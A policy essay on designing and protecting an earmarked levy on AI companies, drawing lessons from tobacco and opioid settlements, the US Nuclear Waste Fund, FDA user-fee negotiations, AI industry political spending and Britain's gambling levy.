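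States still spend little of their tobacco money on prevention. In fiscal year 2026, they will spend $728.6 million on preventing tobacco use and helping people quit, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*. That is 3.4% of the $21.7 billion they will collect from the settlement and tobacco taxes, and 22% of the $3.3 billion that the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommends. Only Maine meets its recommended level. Funding every state at its recommended level would take about 15% of the states' combined tobacco revenue.

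The settlement did lead to some spending on prevention. Singhal (2008), in *Special interest groups and the allocation of public funds*, found that the median state spent nothing on tobacco control before the settlement and $2.30 per person afterwards. States put 20 cents of each additional settlement dollar into tobacco control, but none of each additional dollar of ordinary income. That share is higher than the 3.5% in the table because it measures the effect of extra money, not the average share. Economists would normally expect a state to treat the two dollars alike, since neither came with conditions.

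Singhal's explanation is that politicians reward interest groups that can help bring in money. Consistent with this, states that had not taken part in the lawsuits spent less on tobacco control. If Singhal is right, crisis lines and child-protection charities that campaign for an AI levy may have a better chance of keeping the proceeds than services that do not.

### Selling the future payments

By 2005, 15 states had raised about $16 billion by selling bonds backed by their future tobacco settlement payments. A state that expects $100 million a year for 25 years could sell those payments to investors, who would pay about $1.28 billion upfront if they wanted a 6% return. The current legislature could spend all of it, and later legislatures would have no settlement income for 25 years but would still have to pay for treating smokers.

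States sold most of these bonds between 2002 and 2004, when they were also using settlement money to cover deficits. In 2003 they raised $6.5 billion from bonds, more than the $6.3 billion they received from the tobacco companies that year. In fiscal year 2005, debt payments took 24% of the states' settlement funds, according to SSTI's *Tobacco Settlement*, a summary of GAO's findings.

The settlement gave states a financial interest in continued smoking, and the bonds strengthened it. If cigarette sales fall by 5%, a state that was due $100 million receives about $95 million before the adjustment for inflation. A successful prevention programme therefore reduces the income that could pay for it. A state that has sold its payments may have promised bondholders to cover any shortfall, and even if it has not, a default could make it harder for the state to borrow again.

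In 2003 an Illinois judge told the tobacco company Philip Morris to put up a $12 billion bond before appealing a verdict over its "light" cigarettes. The company warned that it might go bankrupt and miss its next settlement payment. The attorneys general of more than 30 states, whose offices had sued the industry a few years earlier, then asked the court to reduce the bond.

The states' financial interest in continued smoking has limits. They also pay for part of smokers' medical care, and they have often raised cigarette taxes. The inflation adjustment to their payments is at least 3% a year, while analysts in 2007 expected cigarette consumption to fall by nearly 2% a year. If both held, payments would rise by about 1% a year even as people smoked less. Payments would fall only if the drop in sales outweighed the inflation adjustment.

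A fixed percentage levy on chatbot revenue could give a finance minister a similar interest in the growth of companion apps, especially if the money paid for schools or filled a deficit. Cost recovery weakens that interest, because the total raised depends on what the services cost. If sales fell but the number of patients didn't, the rate would rise. A levy law should also ban borrowing against future receipts, except perhaps to pay for buildings that a service will use for as long as the loan lasts.

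### The "truth" campaign

The settlement also created a charitable foundation, now called the Truth Initiative, to reduce youth smoking. The tobacco companies paid for it directly, so its money never went through a state budget. In the early years they provided about $300 million a year for public education. In 2000 the foundation launched a national advertising campaign called "truth", which focused on how tobacco companies had misled people instead of lecturing teenagers about their health.

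Matthew Farrelly and colleagues evaluated the campaign in the *American Journal of Public Health* in 2005. Some areas had seen many more of the adverts than others, so the researchers used national surveys of school pupils to check whether smoking fell further where teenagers had more exposure. They allowed for other influences, such as cigarette prices. Smoking among pupils fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. The researchers attributed about 22% of that fall to the campaign, which is 1.6 percentage points, or about 300,000 fewer young smokers.

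The researchers did not assign the adverts to areas at random, so unmeasured differences between the areas may explain some of the effect. Other causes accounted for most of the fall in smoking. But this is much better evidence than most earmarked funds have, and it is about what happened to teenagers, not just where the money went.

The foundation's independence did not guarantee its income. Most of the companies' payments for public education stopped after 2003. The settlement required these payments to continue only if the participating companies held at least 99.05% of the cigarette market, and smaller competitors had taken more than 0.95%. An AI levy that depended on a few named companies would have the same weakness.

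### The opioid settlements

Companies that made or sold prescription opioid painkillers are due to pay about $60 billion over nearly two decades to settle lawsuits over their part in the addiction crisis. The negotiators wrote spending rules into these agreements to avoid a repeat of the tobacco settlement, according to KFF Health News' *How Governments Spent Opioid Settlement Money* (2025). Most of the agreements require a state to spend at least 85% of its share on tackling opioid addiction and its effects (KFF Health News, *Who's Policing Opioid Settlement Spending?*).

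The money has stayed much closer to its purpose than the tobacco payments did. State and local governments spent or committed nearly $2.7 billion in 2024, including $615 million for treatment, $279 million for medicines that reverse overdoses and $227 million for housing programmes. These three categories made up about 42% of the total, and other spending, such as training addiction workers, also fitted the purpose.

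The rules are loose enough to allow some odd purchases. Governments spent about $3.7 billion of opioid money in 2025, and journalists and researchers examined about 17,500 of that year's expenditures. *Alarm raised over local control of opioid cash in Indiana and elsewhere* (Pattani, 2026) lists $150,000 for street lighting in Camden, New Jersey, $130,000 for surveillance cameras in Carmel, Indiana, and $36,200 for a pickleball court in West Virginia. Local officials control nearly half of the money nationally, and many know little about addiction. In New York, counties bought surveillance cameras and goggles that simulate drunkenness. *Leadership Vacuum* (Pattani, 2026) found that these purchases were probably legal.

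Louisiana gave its sheriffs 20% of the state's opioid settlement money, the largest share for law enforcement in the country, and did not require them to report their spending unless somebody asked. *A State Gave Sheriffs 20% of Its Opioid Settlement Cash* (Pattani, Zuraw and Botic, 2026) found that they spent millions of dollars on police equipment and technology. Of the 64 sheriffs, 38 reported spending a total of $8.1 million. About two-thirds of that went to inappropriate uses, such as overtime for homicide detectives, according to a summary by the Partnership to End Addiction.

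Displacement, in which earmarked money replaces existing funding, can involve much larger sums than the bounce houses and pickleball courts that get most of the attention. Washington, D.C., planned to use about $2.3 million of opioid settlement money in its 2027 budget for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also planned to put at least $5.5 million into treatment centres that the general budget used to fund, according to KFF Health News' *Budget Battle Erupts in Nation’s Capital Over Opioid Settlement Money*. Because the settlements are meant to pay for treatment, a list of purchases would show nothing wrong, even though total spending on treatment would stay flat.

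The city's law requires opioid money to "supplement, and not supplant" other funding. The chair of the commission that advises the city on the money said the plan broke this rule, and the attorney general and a council member questioned whether the Medicaid payment was legal. The health department replied that the council had approved the budget and that the money supported work against addiction. It did not address the complaint that the city had withdrawn general funding.

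State legislatures have made larger transfers. Arizona's legislature gave $115 million to the prison department, and the state's attorney general went to court to stop the transfer but lost. New Jersey's legislature gave $45 million to hospital systems to protect them from federal Medicaid cuts, over its attorney general's objection.

Enforcement is weak partly because the settlements leave it to the drug companies that paid, which gain nothing by checking whether a county spent the money on street lights. A survey of the attorneys general of 56 states and territories, combined with a search of state auditors' websites, found only three states that described how to report misuse. Only Oklahoma had a form specifically for opioid money.

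### Money that nobody spends

The US Nuclear Waste Fund has the opposite problem: the government kept the money but has spent little of it on its intended purpose. Under a 1982 law, nuclear power companies paid the federal government a tenth of a cent for each kilowatt-hour they sold. A household that used 10,000 kilowatt-hours of nuclear power a year contributed about $10. In return, the government was supposed to start taking away used reactor fuel by 1998 and bury it permanently.

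In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for a permanent nuclear waste store. The government spent billions of dollars studying it, but Nevada fought the plan, and the Obama administration abandoned it around 2010. Nuclear power companies kept paying about $750 million a year into the Nuclear Waste Fund until 2014. The payments stopped after a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not justify collecting a fee for a programme it had stopped. The fund holds more than $40 billion, and the country still has no permanent store.

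Taxpayers have meanwhile paid the power companies more than $10 billion in damages because the government broke its contracts to collect the fuel. The damages come from general federal money, not from the fund.

The store has not been built, even though the fees went into a separate account. The fund lends its balance to the Treasury, which spends the cash on other things and owes it back with interest. Congress must approve any spending from the fund in its annual budget, where it competes with other programmes. An AI levy could face the same problem if Parliament had to vote each year before a crisis line received any money. The law could instead require the collector to pay the commissioner automatically every quarter.

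### Which protections have worked

| Protection | Where it helped | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | The Nuclear Waste Fund still has its balance | The government did not build the store |
| Required share for the purpose | Opioid money has gone largely to addiction services | Arizona's legislature gave $115 million to prisons |
| Ban on replacing ordinary funding | Critics in Washington, D.C., had a legal basis for their objection | The city put the replacement in its budget anyway |
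| Published spending | New Jersey's reports exposed off-purpose purchases | Displacement rarely shows up in a list of purchases |
| Independent trustees | The "truth" foundation ran a campaign that reduced youth smoking | Washington's commission could only advise |

Publishing every payment is the cheapest of these protections. New Jersey released its reports on 1 October 2026, and within days DiFilippo (2026), in *Opioid settlement spending shows need for more oversight, NJ advocates warn*, had identified spending on concerts, ice cream, fishing trips and pet sitting. Public records are also becoming more complete: according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *New Database Catalogs More than 7,000 Ways Opioid Settlement Cash*, about a third of the opioid money from 2022 and 2023 was untraceable, compared with about a fifth in 2024. Publication lets people challenge questionable purchases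 before most of the money arrives, but it hasn't stopped such purchases.

Displacement requires a different protection, a maintenance-of-effort rule, which obliges a government to keep up its own spending on a service. A rule that sets a minimum amount is easier to enforce than a general instruction not to "supplant" other funding, which invites arguments about what the government would have spent without the new money. If the mental health service received £100 million before the levy, the law could fix that as the treasury's minimum contribution and raise it each year in line with prices and the number of patients. After a year with 3% inflation and 5% more patients, the minimum would be about £108 million, and an auditor could quickly check whether the treasury had paid it.

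The government could still cut the service's budget in the year before the levy began, so the minimum should be its average budget over several earlier years. Withholding levy money from a government that breaks the rule would hurt patients, so it would be better to make the treasury pay the shortfall automatically.

Trustees need power over the money. Washington's commission held a heated meeting about the city's plan but could not block it, whereas the "truth" foundation controlled its own budget. Governments could give a similar body control of the AI levy account and require it to publish what it spent and what the money achieved. Cashin, Sparkes and Bloom (2017) suggest in *Earmarking for health* that governments check in advance whether they can track earmarked money from collection to spending, and decide how the body that spends it will answer for results.

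None of this can stop a legislature determined to change the law. Britain ring-fences its gambling levy, but a later Parliament could remove that protection. Spending rules also don't help if lawmakers let the charge itself lapse, as Congress did with the Superfund taxes. Strong rules do make diverting the money slower and more visible, which helps most in a bad budget year, when a finance minister is looking for money that few voters will miss.

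### The case against earmarking

Some economists think governments shouldn't earmark money at all. They think a government should decide which services matter most and, separately, find the least harmful taxes to pay for them. The Ball State Center for Business and Economic Research argues that linking the two can leave important programmes short of money while less important ones have more than they need, because one earmarked tax raises more than another. For example, if AI revenue doubled while the number of AI-related fraud cases halved, a fixed-rate levy would give a fraud unit four times as much money per case, while a child-protection hotline might get nothing extra.

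Earmarks can also keep money tied to a problem that has shrunk. Lawmakers might reserve a levy for victims of voice-cloning scams, and two years later banks might find a reliable way to block those scams. The victim service would still have staff, guaranteed income and good reasons to lobby against any change. The Tax Policy Center's *Could Earmarking Taxes Help Reduce the Federal Deficit?* says that earmarks can limit a government's choices after the public's priorities have changed. It also suggests that taxes tied to popular benefits have largely escaped major cuts, so the same rigidity can protect a service that people still need.

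WHO's *Earmarking for health*, a study of many countries' experience, found that earmarks worked better when they were softer and closer to ordinary budgeting. For AI, a softer earmark might cover "services for people harmed by AI products" and let the commissioner divide the money each year. But a purpose that broad makes displacement and odd purchases easier, as the opioid settlements show. The best compromise is probably a broad purpose with a short list of eligible services, which ministers could change only with Parliament's approval.

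The flexibility of general taxation is most valuable when nobody knows where a harm will appear. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of DuckDuckGo, thinks nobody knows which jobs AI will replace, but he still favors an earmarked tax. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he proposes that governments tax AI use immediately and decide later how to spend the proceeds. AI companies would add a surcharge to their token prices, for example 10%, which Weinberg compares with the roughly 10% that employers pay in payroll taxes. The money would go into a "lockbox" outside the general budget, and by law it could be spent only on supporting displaced workers.

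This fixes the purpose but leaves the method open. Lawmakers could later choose longer unemployment benefits, retraining or something nobody has thought of yet. They would also have money ready when job losses came, instead of needing to pass a new tax during a recession. If companies sold $10 billion of tokens a year, a 10% surcharge would raise $1 billion of that, and the fund would have $5 billion after five years, before interest.

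As the Nuclear Waste Fund suggests, a $5 billion fund with no agreed way to spend it could sit idle while displaced workers went without help. Any government with a deficit would also be tempted to take the money for other uses, and few people would defend the fund. Workers who haven't yet lost their jobs don't know they will need it, and no organisation would have staff whose salaries depended on it. If Singhal's account of the tobacco settlement is right, money without an organised group to defend it is especially easy to divert.

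Weinberg's approach also suits harm services less well than support for displaced workers, because crisis lines and child-protection hotlines already exist and could use extra staff now. The approach makes more sense for a harm that may come late, such as any lasting effect of companion apps on children. Even then, the law should set a deadline for agreeing on a plan and a default use for the money. For example, if lawmakers had not agreed within three years, the money could go automatically to existing children's mental health services, on top of their ordinary budgets.

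## How the paying industry can steer the levy

Spending from an AI levy can follow every rule and still serve the companies that pay the levy. Suppose the commissioner choosing which services to fund has £5 million for preventing harm from chatbots. The rules allow it to fund either school lessons on using companion apps sensibly or tests of whether those apps flatter suicidal users. If companies help to choose, the lessons may get the money every year, because they treat the user as the problem and don't call for changes to the product.

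Capture means steering a public body towards the interests of the industry it regulates or that pays for it. It doesn't require bribery. Companies can do it in four main ways, and each should leave different signs.

| Route | How it works | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying over the law and its rate | Companies use campaign money, lobbyists and threats to leave | Exemptions that fit particular companies, or a rate that stays low while services cost more |
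| Seats on the body that runs the levy | Company representatives vote on budgets and grants | Plenty of money for advice to users and little for work on faulty products |
| Bargaining at renewal | Companies support new fees in return for better terms | Terms that companies asked for, and targets for things they value, such as speed |
| The state's dependence on the revenue | Officials protect the income without anyone asking | Resistance to measures that would cut sales, as with states that relied on tobacco money |

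These signs can have innocent explanations. For example, a low rate is right if there is little harm. The evidence of industry influence is stronger when the levy's terms change soon after companies object and other groups never got a comparable hearing.

Giving payers seats on the board that runs a levy makes sense when the levy exists to help them. British potato and vegetable growers voted in 2021 to end the compulsory levies they paid for research and marketing, and leaving that vote to growers took little say away from anyone else. If chatbot companies could vote on funding for a crisis line, however, the callers would bear the consequences. America's universal service charge on telephone companies is a mixed case. Phone companies sit on the board of the private company that runs the fund, alongside representatives of schools, libraries and consumers, but a federal regulator makes the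 final decisions.

### US drug-review fees

The best-documented case of bargaining at renewal comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Drug companies have paid fees towards its reviews since 1992, under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). The fees pay for regulation, so they are not a harm levy. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency and the industry negotiate what the fees will pay for and how fast reviewers will work. Congress then votes on the result.

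In fiscal year 2025 the fees covered $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion cost of drug reviews, or 77%, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Across the whole agency, which also regulates food, medical devices and tobacco, industry fees made up nearly half of the budget that year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026).

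Congress tried to keep taxpayers' money in the programme by letting the FDA collect the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of that money on reviews. The minimum is what the agency spent in 1997, adjusted for inflation, which came to $288 million in 2025. The FDA spent $399 million that year but still depended on companies for most of the cost, because the work had grown much faster than prices.

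This dependence doesn't give the FDA an obvious financial reason to approve any particular drug. Each year the agency sets a revenue target, then sets fees to raise 80% of it from drugs already on the market and 20% from new applications. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the decision. Approving more drugs mostly spreads the same total over more products.

Drug companies have more influence at renewal. The current law expires at the end of September 2027, and the FDA finished fiscal year 2025 with enough in reserve for about 11.5 weeks of operations. The agency can't easily reject a deal that pays for three-quarters of its reviews. Drug companies need a deal too, since they can't sell new drugs without reviewers. AI companies wouldn't need a crisis line in this way, so they would have less to lose if levy talks failed.

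### What the companies won in 2026

The FDA and the industry held 127 sessions in the latest talks, according to Orelli (2026), in *BIO 2026*. Patient and consumer groups met with the agency separately. Their seventh meeting, in May 2026, lasted half an hour, and FDA staff used it to confirm that the negotiations were over. Public Citizen had complained in its *Comments Regarding PDUFA VIII Negotiations* (2025) that these groups could not attend the industry sessions, and argued that Congress should replace as much of the fee money as possible.

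Companies can bargain to change a charge meant to influence their behaviour. The FDA wanted companies to run their first human trials in the United States, so in November 2025 it proposed lower fees for those that did and higher fees for the rest. In February the industry's negotiators, who included staff from Pfizer, Eli Lilly and Amgen, called a threefold difference in fees "excessively punitive" and suggested halving the fee for domestic trials instead, according to minutes in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2026). A week later the FDA agreed to drop the higher fees. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) describes the change as a $10 million penalty becoming a $2 million discount.

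The same thing could happen to an AI levy. Suppose two companion apps each owe £1 million, and one keeps suicidal users talking while the other directs them to help. If the government triples the risky app's charge, the levy raises £4 million. If companies persuade the government to halve the careful app's charge instead, the levy raises £1.5 million. The careful app's advantage shrinks from £2 million to £500,000, and the crisis line has £2.5 million less to spend.

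The industry did not get everything it wanted. The FDA refused to discuss faster checks on plans for human trials in the fee talks. It also kept a new charge for adding a common disease to the approved uses of some rare-disease drugs, despite the industry's concerns. That charge is in the proposed agreement, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026). The FDA must send the package to Congress by 15 January 2027, and Congress can still change it.

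Companies also bargained over Sentinel, the FDA's system for detecting safety problems in drugs already on sale. They wanted more access to its data and quarterly meetings about it, according to minutes from December 2025 in the FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025). Gingery (2025) reported in *US FDA Plans More Sentinel Growth* that they also questioned whether fees should pay for expanding it. The FDA told them some requests were not feasible, and the proposed agreement continues to fund drug-safety work from fees. An AI levy might similarly pay for research into which chatbots harm their users. If its budget came up for negotiation every five years, companies would be bargaining over research that could produce evidence against their own products.

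### Faster reviews and later safety problems

Faster reviews were the most important thing drug companies got for their fees. The average review fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. By 2008 the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Patients also benefit from faster reviews if the drugs are safe.

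In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn tested whether the deadlines affected safety. They found that approvals bunched up just before the deadlines. Compared with drugs approved at other times, those approved in the last two months before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons. They also had 4.4 times the odds of receiving a new "black-box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind, and 3.3 times the odds of the manufacturer discontinuing at least one form of the drug.

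Withdrawals are rare, so the first figure, an odds ratio of 5.5, is very imprecise. If 2% of the other drugs were withdrawn for safety reasons, that ratio would mean about 10% of the drugs approved just before a deadline were too. The study's 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, or from under 3% to 36% in this example. The difference might also arise because difficult drugs take longer to review and cause more problems later. That can't be fully ruled out, although the comparison group included drugs approved after their deadlines, which had taken even longer to review.

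FDA staff replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that the agency's records did not support the finding. Carpenter's team corrected the data and stood by its main conclusion. A more detailed 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again linked approvals just before deadlines to more safety problems.

Research on the wider effects of PDUFA is mixed. Cassie Frank and colleagues found in 2014 that about 27% of drugs approved after the law took effect later received a black-box warning or left the market, compared with 21% of those approved before it. Some of the increase may reflect better monitoring. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approvals had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that were later withdrawn. The faster reviews may well have done more good than harm, even if reviewers rushed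 some decisions.

These studies are stronger evidence about deadlines than about industry funding, because an agency funded entirely by taxpayers could also rush to meet a deadline. Carpenter recommended more flexible reviews and "stable growth in FDA resources", according to the Harvard News Office (2008). But the deadlines were introduced with the fees, and companies were well placed to demand them. AI companies have no similar reason to want a fast crisis line. They would be more likely to ask for a low cost per call, which could lead counsellors to end calls too soon.

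### Tobacco fees

The FDA's tobacco fees work differently. The U.S. Code's *User fees* (2023) set the total at $85 million for 2009 and raised it in steps to $712 million for 2019 and every year after that. Officials divide the total among six classes of product, and then among the companies in each class according to market share. The fees are the only money the FDA may use to regulate tobacco, but they have no expiry date, so tobacco companies can't ask for better terms in return for supporting a renewal.

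Because the total is fixed, the FDA can also discourage smoking without cutting its own budget. If cigarette sales fell by half, companies would still owe $712 million between them.

The formula for the FDA's tobacco user fees is out of date. Consumer prices have risen by more than a quarter since 2019, so the $712 million total buys at least a fifth less than it did then. The six product classes that are charged do not include e-cigarettes, whose makers pay no user fees, according to a statement from the sponsors of a bill to change the fees, published by Capitol Releases. Cigarettes account for almost 84% of the fees in 2026, according to the FDA's *Tobacco User Fee Assessment Formulation by Product Class*, and that money also pays for regulating e-cigarettes. Sen. Shaheen's *Resources to Prevent Youth Vaping Act* would raise the total to $826.2 million and extend the fees to other products,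 but Congress has not passed it.

Companies can also influence a regulator without negotiating its fees. In 2026 ten senators asked the FDA to reverse its authorisation of some flavoured e-cigarettes and to explain what role political appointees may play in tobacco decisions, according to Sen. Merkley's office (*Blumenthal & Merkley Lead Group of 10 Senators*). Setting fees by a statutory formula closes one of the four routes to capture, but companies can still lobby ministers and legislators.

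### AI companies' political money

AI companies and their investors are already spending heavily on American elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. A network called Leading the Future had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, according to an article published by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The network wants to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who push for them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026).

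The industry is divided. Public First Action, a group that favours stronger oversight of AI, had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic. Meta funds its own super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026). Companies may also disagree about a levy's formula, as New Zealand's gambling industry did about the weights in its own, but they are more likely to agree on keeping the total low.

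Leading the Future and Public First's network spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of that, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing one candidate for Congress, Alex Bores. Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, lost. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races and reported $34 million in cash.

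The money did not reliably win elections. Most Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in the general election lost, including their biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). It is also unclear whether the spending on Bores decided that race, but a legislator thinking of sponsoring an AI levy will have noticed it. Companies could also save a lot from a lower levy. On industry revenue of $10 billion, cutting the rate from 2% to 1% would save them $100 million a year, nearly five times what the two networks spent on Bores.

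Companies also lobby between elections. Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and other large AI companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying on all issues, including AI, in the first half of 2025, according to research cited in Built In's *The 2026 Midterms Could Decide AI’s Future*.

### Company data and threats to leave

Officials would also need the industry's help to run the levy. Faivre and Cen note that governments struggle to compete with private companies for AI specialists. Suppose a company earns £500 million from a general assistant, and the levy is 5.6% on companionship and 0.7% on everything else. If companionship makes up 20% of the assistant's use, the company owes £8.4 million. If its engineers classify only 10% as companionship, it owes about £6 million. Officials without their own specialists would find it hard to check that figure. If independent sampling repeatedly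 showed more companionship than the company reported, that would be a sign of capture or underpayment.

A company may also threaten to launch its products elsewhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the planned AI Act. A few days later he said it had no plans to leave. A threat to delay one new feature or build a data centre in another country is more believable, because carrying it out would cost the company less.

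### When one company pays 40%

An AI levy may depend on very few companies. Suppose one company earns £800 million of the £2 billion in the invented market used earlier. At a rate of 0.95%, it pays £7.6 million of the £19 million levy, or 40%. If the company leaves the country, the mental health service loses that income, but its existing patients still need treatment.

To raise £19 million from the remaining £1.2 billion of revenue, the government would have to increase the rate to 1.58%. The other companies would fairly object to paying two-thirds more because a competitor had left. If customers moved half of the lost £800 million to those companies over the next year, a rate of 1.19% would then be enough, but it would raise too little for the service until they had moved. A levy based on earlier years' accounts would take even longer to reflect the companies' new revenue.

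The departure would also make the next threat to leave more serious, because the market share of a company earning £500 million would rise from 25% to 42%. If ministers instead cut the rate to keep the first company, the second would learn to ask for a cut too.

If the company threatens to leave, a reserve would make it easier for ministers to refuse its demands, because it would temporarily cover the £7.6 million annual funding gap. A reserve equal to one year's spending, £19 million, would cover the gap for two and a half years. One equal to 11.5 weeks' spending, like the FDA's, would cover it for about 29 weeks. The company would also lose £800 million in sales if it left.

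### Limiting the industry's control

| Remedy | What it prevents | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Formula in statute | Bargaining over the rate at each renewal | It can go out of date, as the tobacco fees have |
| Collection by a tax or licensing authority | Services having to ask companies for money | Companies can still lobby over the rate |
| Spending decided by a different body | The collector favouring services that payers like | Ministers may appoint people close to the industry |
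| No seats for payers | Companies voting on budgets | Consultants and former executives may take their place |
| Reserve | A sudden gap when a company leaves or refuses to pay | Companies may press for a smaller one |
| Published contacts | Secret deals | Officials can write vague minutes |

Setting the levy by a formula in statute would probably help most, provided that officials update the figures every year and ministers can add new products. The levy should have no expiry date, and the previous rate should continue if an annual update is missed. Companies would then gain nothing by delaying talks. Parliament could still review the scheme every few years without putting its income at risk.

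Having separate bodies collect and spend the levy reduces the influence that large payers gain from the state's dependence on the revenue. A tax authority that passes on every pound has little reason to treat them leniently, and a commissioner with a guaranteed budget doesn't need to please them. The separation doesn't help if the finance ministry can keep any surplus.

The FDA's published minutes show who proposed the half fee, when, and which companies sent staff. But *Written Comments on the Reauthorization of PDUFA*, by the patient-safety group NCHR, says that minutes of past talks were "too vague to be informative" and asks that outsiders at least be able to watch. An AI levy law could require officials to publish each company's written proposals along with the minutes, and to list private meetings with ministers.

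### Why companies should still have a voice

Companies that pay a levy have a reason to look for waste that few taxpayers would notice. In the Sentinel talks, the drug industry asked for an annual breakdown of spending by source. The proposed PDUFA agreement includes about $56 million in administrative savings and an independent assessment that could lead to lower fees from 2030. It also lowers the maximum reserve, which would save companies money but leave the FDA more exposed if fees stopped.

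AI companies would also know things that officials might miss. For instance, they could warn that customers were moving from text to voice, or that a definition of "companion app" no longer matched how people used chatbots. A levy designed without that knowledge could charge the wrong products for years.

Companies save money from any cut, whether or not it removes waste. A company that pays 40% of the levy saves £400,000 when the commissioner cuts £1 million, even if the money was paying for counsellors. Companies should therefore be able to see the accounts and submit written objections, which the commissioner would have to answer in public, but they shouldn't have a vote. Patient and consumer groups should get the same papers and as many meetings as the companies. They may also need a small grant from the levy to hire specialists, since the companies already employ many.

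## Keeping funded services and research independent

A service that depends on an industry's donations may hesitate to publish unfavourable findings about its donors. For about two decades, Britain funded much of its gambling treatment and research with donations from gambling operators, then moved to a compulsory levy. Operators can no longer choose to stop paying, but the changeover left some services without money or unsure of their future.

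### The voluntary system

The Gambling Commission's licence rules required operators to give something each year to research, education or treatment but set no minimum, and some gave as little as £1. GambleAware, the charity that received most of the money and decided which services and studies to fund, asked for 0.1% of gross gambling yield, which would have been £50,000 for an operator with a yield of £50 million.

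GambleAware began in 2002 as the Gambling Industry Charitable Trust. Its closing report (GambleAware, 2026) describes an early attempt at independence that failed. From 2009 one body raised the money and another spent it, but the government and others involved decided that this was not working, and the two merged in 2012. Half of the merged charity's trustees had links to the industry, and the last of them had left by 2018.

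In 2020 the five largest operators promised GambleAware £100 million over four years. This made its income more predictable, but also left it dependent on five companies that could decline to renew the promise. By then GambleAware was in effect responsible for a large public service. Its treatment network provided most of the gambling treatment and support in Britain, and treated 11,960 people in 2024/25.

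### Did the donations influence the work?

The clearest evidence that industry funding does damage is that some people refused to have anything to do with it. In February 2022 Claire Murdoch, NHS England's mental health director, told GambleAware that the health service would stop taking its money for specialist gambling clinics. Murdoch wrote in *Ceasing of the dual commissioning and funding by Gamble Aware* (2022) that patients had expressed concern about using services paid for by the industry, and that clinicians saw a conflict of interest. Murdoch did not allege that anyone had altered a patient's treatment, and thanked GambleAware for helping the clinics to open sooner. But even if treatment is unaffected, industry funding can keep patients from getting help by putting them off going to a clinic.

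Some researchers also refused the money. For *Fair Game* (2013), Rebecca Cassidy and colleagues at Goldsmiths, University of London, interviewed researchers, policymakers and people in the industry. They concluded that dependence on industry support had steered gambling research towards individual problem gamblers and away from the industry and its products. This can happen even if every researcher is honest. If ten people could study gambling machines and the four most sceptical of the industry won't take its money, the other six will probably ask different questions than those four would have.

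In 2022, May van Schalkwyk and colleagues found a similar slant in teaching materials from industry-funded youth programmes in Britain. The materials focused on young people's choices and self-control, with much less on how companies design and market gambling. The study examined only the materials' content, so it can't show whether the lessons led any pupil to gamble more. In a randomised experiment with online gamblers, also published in 2022, Philip Newall and colleagues found no sign that the industry slogan "When the fun stops, stop" reduced betting. That slogan came from a separate industry body, not from GambleAware.

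GambleAware replied that it did not act on operators' requests about how to use their money and did not report to them. It published its donations every quarter and had rules for dealing with donors. In 2024 the Charity Commission reviewed a complaint about its funding and found no evidence that the industry had influenced its operations or decisions. GambleAware also campaigned for the compulsory levy, even though it risked losing its own role. This is good evidence that operators weren't dictating its grants, but weaker evidence about the wider effect on research, because a review of a charity's decisions doesn't show which studies researchers chose not to propose.

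Published results give mixed evidence on whether industry funding biases research. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues (2019) compared studies of "responsible gambling" measures and found that industry-funded ones were not significantly more likely to confirm their hypotheses. Several of these researchers had taken industry money themselves, and their comparison could not show whether funding biased the choice of questions. There is much more evidence from medicine. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers reached favourable conclusions about 34% more often than other studies, so if 60% of other studies favoured a product, about 80% of sponsored ones would.

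### Who decides under the levy

The Gambling Commission collects the compulsory levy and passes the money on as ministers direct. The UK government has fixed how much goes to each purpose. The sums below are shares of the first year's total, just under £120 million.

| Purpose | Share | Who chooses what to fund | Approximate amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment | 50% | NHS England and the Scottish and Welsh governments | £60m |
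| Prevention | 30% | The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (OHID), part of England's health department, and the Scottish and Welsh governments | £36m |
| Research | 20% | UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, with a small part for the Gambling Commission | £24m |

A programme board monitors the whole system. Its ten members sit on it because of the public posts they hold, and a director from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS) chairs it, according to SBC News' *DCMS updates governance remit of new UK gambling levy*. DCMS ministers and the Treasury approve the allocations, and the commissioners choose the projects. The board does not make detailed spending decisions, and operators have no role at any stage.

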